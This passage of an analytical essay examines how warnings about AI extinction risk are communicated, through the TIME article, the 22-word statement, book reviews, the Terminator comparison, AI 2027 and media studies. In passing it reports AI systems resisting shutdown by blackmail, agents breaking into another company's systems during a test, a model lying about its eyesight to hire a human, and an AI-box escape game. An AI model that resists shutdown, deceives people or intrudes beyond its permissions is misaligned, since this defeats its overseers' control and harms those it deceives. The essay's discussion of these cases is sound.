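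The best criticism in the thread is of Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious. When a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots and feel less free to ask why anyone would believe it. The critic recommends stating concerns plainly while signalling which ones a newcomer may doubt. Newcomers can more easily accept, for example, that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares largely agreed. But in the same discussion he wrote that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the danger is really small, and other readers replied that they knew of informed sceptics who put it at about 1% or lower.

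### An article in TIME

In March 2023 Yudkowsky refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger. He wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

He did explain why an AI that cared nothing for people might kill them, and how. It would have other uses for their atoms, and it could act outside its computers by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Humanity could not learn from the mistake of building it, he wrote, because everyone would be dead. He said much less about why the AI wouldn't care. Beyond saying that nobody knows how to make it care, he left out most of the reasoning about goals that took up so much of Bostrom's and Piper's explanations.

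The day after the article appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the president's press secretary about it. He reduced the long article to the claim that everyone would die without an indefinite pause, dropping both the words "most likely" and the condition that somebody builds a superhuman AI. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023) records laughter when he asked whether she would agree that everyone dying "does not sound good". "It sounds crazy," he went on. "But is it?" She replied that there was a comprehensive process in place. The next question was whether President Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger does not depend on consciousness. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), in the *Independent*, led with the laugh, which seems to have been partly about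 Doocy's delivery.

The article's proposals for enforcement caused a different kind of trouble. Besides the airstrikes on rogue data centres, Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to run some risk of nuclear war. Within two days he added notes to say that he meant lawful force in support of a treaty, and that the nuclear risk was of retaliation by another country. He also defended his frankness, arguing that laws and treaties rest on force and that a writer who admits this lets honest opponents reply that the treaty isn't worth the force. This is a good argument for bluntness, because a vague call for "international agreement" would have hidden the airstrikes. He was less fair to readers who thought he wanted nuclear strikes. He assumed that somebody had lied to them, but they could easily have misread the passage themselves, since it ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing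 "a full nuclear exchange".

People who shared his fears reacted in different ways. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* thought that a prominent member of the community was now calling for pre-emptive military strikes, and that it was time to take warnings about crazy-sounding moral reasoning seriously. Another compared the White House clip to the film satire *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet. According to a profile in TIME (2023), Yudkowsky said after a podcast appearance that February that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but "people listened instead".

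### Twenty-two words and 350 names

The Center for AI Safety took almost the opposite approach in May 2023. Its *Statement on AI Risk* called the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war in one 22-word sentence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long. According to the preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern.

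The statement was deliberately short. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message", and that a brief statement could unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the danger and the remedy. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction* also thought the statement attracted such a broad list of signatories only because it committed them to so little. More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman, who had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the new statement had hardly any more.

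The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) relied on the names of the statement's signatories, rather than an explanation, to persuade readers. It listed the heads of three leading AI companies, the two most-cited computer scientists and the writers of standard textbooks. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the statement made, because two dangers can both deserve priority without being equally large.

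Journalists and academics noticed the missing explanation at once. Roose wrote that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI who knew and respected many of the signatories, complained in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that they had given no tangible scenario, which left readers with a general sense of alarm they could not act on. The center's website described eight categories of risk, and he thought it was unclear how any of them except weaponisation could lead to extinction. John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more relaxed, and told Columbia Journalism Review that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible downsides of AI seriously.

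Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't believe in the extinction risk at all. He said he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and should have focused on the word "extinction". He also agreed with the suggestion in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that most of those who signed thought runaway AI was still some way off. It is not known how many others read the statement as Schneier did. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.1% could both have signed sincerely, so the list shows that many experts thought the subject respectable but gives little indication of how frightened they were.

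### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a title as blunt as the TIME article and a whole volume of explanation behind it, but it still drew the usual criticism. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics, and said that threatening military strikes on countries that break an AI ban had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* called the review scathing and deserved.

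Reviewers closer to the subject liked the book's message more than its writing. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it a "chore to read". Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, found it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they never fully explain. Goertzel had made much the same complaint fifteen years earlier. The forum post *I enjoyed most of IABIED* called the first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and advised readers to skip the last. Its writer was not persuaded and thought Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to answer crucial counterarguments, but would still happily recommend the book to lay readers.

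A supportive LessWrong *Book Review* still wanted to change the book's title. It added the conditions the title omits, so that the claim became that everyone dies if somebody builds *superintelligence* under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agreed with all of that except the certainty, and would put "probably" before "dies".

### What bluntness can cost

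That missing "probably" is a small example of the most common objection, overconfidence. TIME's profile reported that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99%. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a spring 2023 forum post, allows that such confidence may be rational under certain assumptions, but predicts that busy people won't stay to hear those assumptions and will "assume he's crazy". A speaker who believes 99% can't honestly say 60%, but can explain which assumptions the number depends on and what would change it. Lawfare's review of the book observed that much had changed in AI since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed the same, and a listener may fairly ask what evidence would change his mind.

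The same forum post warns about polarisation. As the evidence for man-made climate change grew stronger and experts converged, about half the American public became more sceptical. The writer admits that the reasons are unclear, but suspects that people drift towards the beliefs their social group rewards. If so, blunt warnings are most harmful once they become a badge of one political side. By the spring of 2026 this had not happened along party lines. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a spokesman for the Future of Life Institute named Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders as backers of one declaration on AI policy, though they do not necessarily fear extinction. But Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on civil rights and AI, told the newspaper that the money pouring into opposing camps had already polarised policymakers.

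False alarms can also erode an audience's trust. In the *Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but acknowledged that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Shariatmadari also counted Y2K, the fear that computers would break down on 1 January 2000, as a failed prediction, but that example is doubtful because programmers had spent years fixing the problem.

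The TIME article, the 22-word statement and the book set no date for the disaster, and all three are about systems that nobody had yet built, so nothing has refuted them. But people who hear "everyone dies" may still stop listening if everyone is alive a few years later. Even a careful forecaster can lose an audience this way. If each of five new AI systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all five turn out harmless is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. A forecaster who had given those odds would then have been right, but the public would remember five false alarms. A forecaster who had said 99% each time could not claim to have been right about the odds. Advocates can reduce this risk by giving a probability and saying clearly whether they mean today's systems or future ones.

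For years the blunt message also depended heavily on Yudkowsky, and reviewers often discuss him along with the argument. Collier calls the book "marginally less condescending" than what came before. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes MIRI as a loosely organised group of weird people, one of whom won't stop wearing a sparkly top hat in public. Alexander once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups that had Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton as a spokesman, and MIRI answered that it offered "moral clarity". Clarity can be valuable in a field where, as Alexander says, most people are uncertain and confused. But when one man is closely identified with a warning, his manner and his old prediction about nanotechnology give people easy reasons to dismiss it. More speakers would help, and by 2026 advocates were paying to find them.

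### Hiring the messengers

In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported on an event in Berkeley at the end of an eight-week fellowship for about a dozen online content creators. Some of them had made videos about romance novels or climate change. During the fellowship, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, which could be effects on jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. For the previous decade, donors had mostly funded efforts to persuade elite institutions.

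The change brought much larger audiences. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and another, on Hank Green's science channel SciShow, got 1.8 million. Green says he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us", so a sponsor can reach a creator's audience even if the creator doubts its message.

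Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who spoke at the event, advises against jargon such as "recursive self-improvement". He tells strangers in bars and airports that he is an AI researcher and thinks "we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more. This is close to what Soares recommends. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, said his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. Soares wants people to use the words that best match their beliefs, whereas Spartz chose the word that drew more viewers, which is all that YouTube rewards, though the same word may do both.

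Critics have also blamed blunt warnings for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry insiders blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and Lehane's company clearly benefits if its critics are quieter. Yudkowsky had distinguished lawful enforcement of a treaty from private violence in his notes to the TIME article, but people who know only the book's title won't have read those notes.

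## Whether comparison with The Terminator misleads

People who say in public that AI might kill everyone are soon asked, "Like *The Terminator*?", and advocates disagree about how to answer. In the 1984 film, an American military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Some people survive and fight back, so Skynet sends an android back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born. In *Terminator 2* (1991) it sends a better android to kill him as a boy. The androids take up most of the screen time, and the nuclear war happens offscreen.

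### The case for answering no

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played Kelsey Piper a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked her whether the threat was real. Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. She thought science fiction had damaged work on the subject, because people imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns, and they naturally find that ridiculous. The blogger skluug quotes her answer and disagrees with it in a 2022 post, *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*.

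The writer Sam Harris had made a similar complaint in 2018, when he interviewed Yudkowsky for his podcast and called spontaneous malice in machines a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky answered that nobody sensible expects computer chips to defy physics and start wanting to hurt people, and that everyone was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. In 2019 Dylan Matthews gave a Vox article the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier."

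These advocates worry that people who picture the film will expect hatred, guns and a war that humans can win, when the concern is about a capable system with the wrong goal. The picture can also suggest the wrong defence. In MIRI's interview transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Harris says the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson would deal with a misbehaving AI by unplugging it or shooting it with a shotgun. Yudkowsky thought Tyson should imagine being shut in a box himself, with a less intelligent guard pointing a gun at him. Tyson would then think about what the guard was likely to believe, rather than shout demands for money and an internet connection.

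### The case for answering yes

According to skluug, the Terminator films and warnings about AI extinction risk share two premises. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not have their goals. These premises are plausible enough to support many popular stories, and they are also why AI might be dangerous. So an advocate who denies the likeness makes listeners feel stupid about something they understood correctly.

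Skynet doesn't hate anyone, either. A character in the first film explains that it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, it learns so fast that its operators panic and try to shut it down. It fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. People who remember a hateful machine may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI villain calls humanity a plague. Aryeh Englander, who commented on the post, had often repeated the usual complaints about Skynet, but when he watched *Terminator 2* he found it not so far from the real concern.

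Yglesias took skluug's side in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay in his newsletter Slow Boring. He has seen both films dozens of times but suspects most people remember only an android in a leather jacket. He would accept the comparison and then point to Skynet. In his sample party conversation, an AI safety researcher responds to the comparison with "Basically!", explains that the worry isn't androids with shotguns, and describes a system built to defend the country that decided humanity was the real threat. This answer takes a few seconds and corrects the most likely misunderstanding.

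Some of his other reasons are weaker. He thinks researchers who fear AI should embrace the films because researchers who don't fear it find them annoying, but people also get annoyed by comparisons that are wrong. He likes the third film because it shows that destroying one laboratory only delays Skynet, since rival armies go on building such systems. He concludes that a ban on AI research would just give China the lead, so researchers have to find a way to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky wants an international ban, and a film can't show which of them is right.

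The argument about honesty is stronger. If an advocate says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Soares makes the same complaint about people who have extreme fears but propose mild measures. At first skluug called denying the resemblance "fundamentally dishonest", but withdrew this as too idealistic in a later post, *followup on terminator*. Whether two things are alike is partly a matter of opinion, and a busy listener may decide within seconds whether to hear more.

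A commenter called Mauricio thought engineers and policy officials were especially likely to dismiss anything silly, and might suspect that the speaker had got the whole idea from a film. In Englander's experience, however, people who thought of *The Terminator* found the danger no less plausible, easily set aside the robots and time travel, and seemed to feel the risk more vividly. Neither commenter measured these effects, and they may have had different audiences in mind.

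On the podcast, Piper had suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as an alternative comparison. skluug thinks extinction by AI looks much more like *The Terminator*. But the two comparisons are about different things. Philip Morris is a good example of a business that keeps selling a dangerous product, but unlike the machines in *The Terminator*, cigarettes don't resist attempts to get rid of them.

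### The comparison, feature by feature

| Feature | The films | The warning | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet treats people as a threat | A system has the wrong goal, and people are in its way | Good |
| Route to power | The military gives Skynet its weapons | People hand over control, or the system gains it by hacking, deceit or persuasion | Partial |
| Balance of forces | A long war that people can win | People have little chance against a superintelligence | Poor |
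| Time travel | Drives the plot | None | None |
| Human survival | Survivors organise and fight | Everyone dies, or people live on without control | Poor |

In the second Terminator film, Skynet acts to avoid being switched off, and advocates argue that almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to do the same. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* objects that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell points out that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. Yudkowsky had used coffee to argue the opposite, that a sufficiently intelligent machine sent to fetch some would have a reason not to let anyone turn it off. If Mitchell is right, the film and the warning share a mistake, but the film still accurately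 shows what the advocates believe.

Skynet's route to power matches only some versions of the warning. Its makers connect it to everything and remove human decisions from strategic defence, so it never has to escape. Yudkowsky has tried to show that a system without weapons could talk its way out. When someone on a mailing list insisted that he could always keep an AI in its box, Yudkowsky played the AI in an online chat and promised to pay him $10 if he held out for a couple of hours. The man later sent a signed message admitting that he had let Yudkowsky out. This was a single game with little at stake, but it illustrates a route to power that a film about gunfights would not bring to mind.

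A dispute about Vox's article shows how easily a writer trying to avoid comparison with *The Terminator* can misdescribe how AI might cause a catastrophe. Matthews drew on *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought the stereotype of a malicious system catching its creators by surprise was probably wrong. The post describes a failure in two parts. In the first, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, without achieving what they actually want, such as fewer crimes. Society gradually loses the ability to control its direction, perhaps without any moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain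 of failures too large for people to recover from, and the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate.

Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, and described machines that are great at getting people to do what they want. When someone pointed out the mistake, Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood him. He had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and he thought his word choice had probably misled people. He also said that the second part "really is more like Terminator". The article, which argued that an AI disaster would look little like the film, had therefore misdescribed the half of the scenario that did look like it. Christiano couldn't tell whether the misunderstanding had led to the article's angle or the reverse. In a reply under skluug's post, someone who appears to be Matthews admits to not having seen *The Terminator*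 in a while.

The films mislead most about how evenly matched humans and machines would be. A commenter called Gavin complained that they spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they give to it, because they are about people beating robots in physical fights. Gavin expects humanity to lose to a misaligned superintelligence at once, without a war. In reply, skluug said that there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance, and that an advocate can call the real danger "worse than Terminator". Christiano expects a less abrupt disaster than Gavin does, but also thinks a fair fight is unlikely. In the discussion of his post, he said that failure would come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war.

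The plot also needs survivors. Bostrom once asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and with nobody to replace it. He wrote that this might be much more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. An audience used to films with survivors may assume that somebody always survives. The time travel probably misleads nobody, though it makes the comparison sound sillier.

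Advocates can also choose another film. Sinai and Synapses' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, an article about Soares, compares AI to Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse plays a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't stop it, so the room floods. The broom has no enemies and is only carrying out an instruction, so it illustrates a badly chosen goal better than Skynet does. But the broom never outwits anyone, and Mickey's master stops it as soon as he comes home.

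### Predictions that follow a film plot

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a different complaint in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published by Understanding AI in the summer of 2024. He argues that many predictions of doom contain the same simplifications that films make when they portray history. In *The Imitation Game*, for example, Alan Turing has a sudden idea in a bar, races back to his machine and breaks a German code within minutes, with a team of about six. Thousands of people actually worked at Bletchley Park, and they spent months refining their methods. Lee still thinks it is silly to dismiss a prediction as science fiction, because talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

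Lee finds a similar turning point in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI may improve itself into a superintelligence within days or even minutes. He replies that AI has already begun to help improve AI, and that the process is gradual. By his count, Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 describes more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to filter or write training data. Yet the number of people credited grew from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. He also doubts that there would be a single villain. Companies run many copies of each model for different customers, so a person threatened by one AI could ask another for help. He thinks people wrongly imagine AI as a person with ambitions of its own. Waymo's driving software can decide to go round a parked car, but it doesn't choose its passengers or set the fare.

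Later events have weakened parts of this argument. Lee saw no reason to give a scientific assistant the power to hack into somebody's data centre, but two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. More than one agent took part, so having many copies of an AI does not guarantee that they will restrain each other. If the same training gave all of them the same flaw, a person who asked one for protection from another might not get it.

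His criticism of the sudden turning point is still useful, because the claim that AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on that feature of one story. Christiano's scenario, for example, starts with many systems in ordinary use and a long decline. If an advocate presents the overnight leap as the only way extinction would happen, listeners who find the leap implausible may reject the whole warning.

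### Films as evidence

LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence* defines this mistake as drawing conclusions about the real world from things invented for a story, and traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that more than half the time when he brings up advanced AI, people first respond by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thinks people don't believe the films but treat them like history from another planet, asking, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?"

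He explains part of the problem in bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one future from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four futures are left, and two more bits identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few futures worth discussing, and somebody who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the search for that evidence.

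Yglesias uses Skynet to explain a claim and argues for the claim separately, so he mostly avoids treating the film as evidence. Yudkowsky thinks even using a film as an illustration does harm, because it also determines which questions people ask, such as who would win the war. He cites research in which glimpsing a single word shifted people's judgements. Some well-known results of that kind have since failed to replicate, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

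People can also retell real events as film plots. Quanta Magazine's essay examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 couldn't solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, so it hired a human online and pretended to have a vision impairment. Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire a human, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's published account had left this out too. The model did produce the lie about its eyesight, but the full story shows much less initiative. An advocate who tells the short version shocks the audience but risks being corrected later.

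In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars thought the dominant stories, about terrible threats or miraculous solutions, distract and mislead the public. This is informed opinion, not a measurement of what audiences believe. The scholars wanted more stories about everyday uses such as cooking or care for the elderly. Such stories would improve public understanding of AI but would be little help in explaining extinction.

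### The asteroid films

Asteroid risk is the main precedent for fiction doing some good. The philosopher Toby Ord tells the history in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and in 1980 they proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then won support from both parties in Congress for a programme to search the sky for asteroids. A comet later hit Jupiter, and *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998. Ord thinks these events helped to cement public interest while the support stayed bipartisan. By 2020 astronomers had found about 95% of the estimated 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across.

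The science and the political support came first, so the films can at most have helped sustain the programme. Their accuracy doesn't seem to have mattered much. In *Armageddon*, oil drillers split an asteroid the size of Texas with a nuclear bomb, but Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work even on an asteroid ten kilometres across.

AI is a harder case than asteroids because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths, and because companies make money by building AI. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. *The Terminator* had also been out for nearly 40 years when skluug wrote, yet skluug complained that hardly anyone was working on the problem. Advocates who kept disowning the film may be partly to blame, but there were few of them for most of that time.

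### Why detail makes a story vivid and less likely

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will one day wipe out humanity. Now add the details of Skynet's story, with invented probabilities:

| Story so far | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity | | 10% |
| The AI is a military system | 20% | 2% |
| It attacks because its operators try to switch it off | 50% | 1% |
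| It does so by starting a nuclear war | 10% | 0.1% |

Each detail makes the story easier to picture, but the full version is a hundred times less likely than the general claim. Whatever numbers we choose, the full version can't be more likely, because the general claim is true in every future that contains the details. Yet people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a general one. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood somewhere in North America. The earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes it easier to imagine.

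Refuting one story should therefore barely change the general estimate. If Skynet's exact plot turned out to be impossible, the person in the example should lower that estimate from 10% to about 9.9%. Christiano writes, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

In 2014 the engineer Alan Winfield argued that the risk was improbable because it depended on a long sequence of events. Scientific American quotes his list: people build AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and nobody manages to pull the plug. Each step supports his argument only if the disaster requires it, and at least one looks optional. In 2018 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games without understanding or redesigning itself in any deep way. He now thought it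 more plausible that AI could become dangerous before it had completely rewritten itself.

*AI 2027*, the best-known recent story about AI catastrophe, is deliberately detailed. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It describes an invented company, OpenBrain, and gives a date for each development. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo went through the scenario with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In the scenario, AI becomes good enough to do the work of software engineers in early 2027, then AI research speeds up, and AI goes on to do other jobs. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, people slow down in time to keep it under control.

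The group believed that writing a full scenario would make them notice questions and connections they would miss in a general forecast. The dates also give readers worried about the real future something to check, which *The Terminator* can't. The story also reached people who would probably never have opened a technical report. Vice President J. D. Vance told Douthat that he had read the story.

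*AI 2027* is named for the year its writers thought most likely, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. If 2027 passed uneventfully, their forecast would look like a false alarm even though it hadn't been refuted. Readers given a single plot may also overlook the alternatives. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) avoids this by going through several general bad scenarios. Its writer worries that either AI or a small group of unelected people could control humanity, and objects to some safety measures because they would concentrate power. A reader who has only Skynet in mind could easily support those measures without seeing that danger.

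## How news coverage has framed the risk

Critics of the extinction warnings say journalists inflate the danger, while advocates say they trivialise it. Both can be right, even about the same article, because an editor can put a picture of a killer robot above a report mostly about office jobs.

### A parody and its targets

In 2014 Scott Alexander turned the advocates' complaints into jokes. In Slate Star Codex's *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, a post on the blog he then wrote, he imagined journalists covering other disasters in the way they covered AI. The jokes copy these habits:

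- Starting from fiction. A report on terrorists who might take over a failed state opens with action films and Tom Clancy thrillers.
- Putting film pictures on sober articles. A rigorous explanation of climate change appears under an image from *The Day After Tomorrow*, with the Statue of Liberty buried in ice.
- Setting trivial harms beside enormous ones. A nuclear war could destroy civilisation, and it could also put thousands of people out of work.
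- Swapping the danger for a more familiar one. An asteroid could hit the Earth at any time, but landslides are already blocking roads, so the answer may be to stabilise the nation's cliffs.
- Answering a warning about the future with a fact about the present. Global warming could run out of control if carbon dioxide reaches 500 parts per million, but levels "are not that high yet".
- Refuting one scenario as if that settled the matter. Russia might invade Ukraine by dropping the 5th Battalion in at night, but the 5th Battalion can't make night drops, so Russia will not invade.
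- Treating the subject as a hobby. "Meteorology nerds" turn "their giant brains" to a hurricane, and a plague that kills everyone it infects is fascinating if you happen to like microbiology.

Nearly all of these make a danger look smaller. The film picture could make it look bigger, or could just make a serious article look silly. The 5th Battalion joke picks out the plainest error, because Russia has other battalions, just as AI could cause a catastrophe without following Skynet's plot. (Russia did launch a full-scale invasion, in 2022.)

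A couple of the jokes are less fair. The present level of a danger is worth reporting, and Hubinger himself says that the risk from current models is low, though a report should not stop there. The reporter who moves from the asteroid to the landslides is doing roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues later recommended to campaigners, which was to start with harms people already recognise.

One commenter under the post defended the reporters, arguing that "AI" named an academic field that mostly made useful programs, and that in 2014 only a few researchers, many of them outside the mainstream, were talking about extinction. A journalist who called a computer science department would have heard little alarm and written accordingly. Alexander also admitted that the press had done much better than he expected. His parody shows which habits annoyed advocates, but not how common those habits were.

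### What researchers have counted

Several researchers have measured how the press covers AI, though few set out to measure talk of extinction. Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted British headlines by theme. Horváthová searched British newspapers for articles about AI as an existential risk. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared popular news sites before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared newspapers in four parts of the world. (This is Andrew Piper of McGill University, not Kelsey Piper.)

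| Study | Material | Period | Extinction or any danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines | January to May 2023 | Any danger |
| Horváthová | 196 UK newspaper articles, five of them read closely | 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023 | Extinction, AI taking control and autonomous weapons |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 news sites | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Any danger, with a separate count of articles on human-level AI |
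| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 others, from 12 news organisations | January 2022 to September 2024 | Any reason for caution |

According to Horváthová, Roe and Perkins put 248 headlines, or 37%, in a group called "impending danger", more than in any other group. The label covers danger in general, so 37% is not the share of headlines about AI wiping people out. A headline is also a poor guide to its article. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that Roe and Perkins also found a general effort to demystify the technology.

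Of the four, only Horváthová searched for the extinction warning, though she also included autonomous weapons, which can kill people without threatening the species. Her search returned 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Most of these mentioned the risk only in passing.

She then closely read five articles, chosen to cover the range of treatments. The *Daily Mail* asked whether people were creating a monster that would enslave them, and ended by suggesting that they abandon AI. An opinion piece in *The Guardian* called talk of extinction silly and a distraction. Two Oxford professors listed six ways to contain AI in *The Times*. A Scottish newspaper mentioned the prime minister's meeting with AI companies about an "existential threat", then moved on to disinformation and the opportunities for Scotland's life sciences. This shift resembles the one in Alexander's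 example of the asteroid and landslides.

All five articles gave little space to how AI might cause extinction. The writer typically quoted an influential person on the risk and then changed the subject. Five articles chosen for their differences can't represent the whole press, and Horváthová says she dislikes this kind of coverage. But her larger finding, that most of the 196 articles mentioned the risk only in passing, needs much less interpretation, and another reader could check it.

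Her remaining example shows that exaggeration does not always start with journalists. *The Independent* reported the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement under the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The statement did not make that claim, but the center's own press release had.

### More danger, but what kind?

Ryazanov and colleagues had a much larger sample, so they used software to label the situations that words describe. "Warn", for example, implies a speaker and something to warn about. They listed the labels connected with danger and counted how often these appeared in sentences that mention AI. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it, and the label for warnings became three times as common relative to the rest.

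Their list also includes theft, arrest and weapons, so a sentence about police using AI to catch a thief would count. To check for this, two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35% for one reader, 31% for the other) and about two thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%). Journalists did begin to write about AI as a threat more often.

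Much of the growth was in sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these may have been about extinction, but a phrase like "the dangers of AI" is too vague to tell. The best clue is the share of articles that mention artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that extinction warnings usually involve. It was about 1.9% in both periods. This measure is imperfect, because a journalist can write about extinction without using the term, or use it in an optimistic article about curing diseases.

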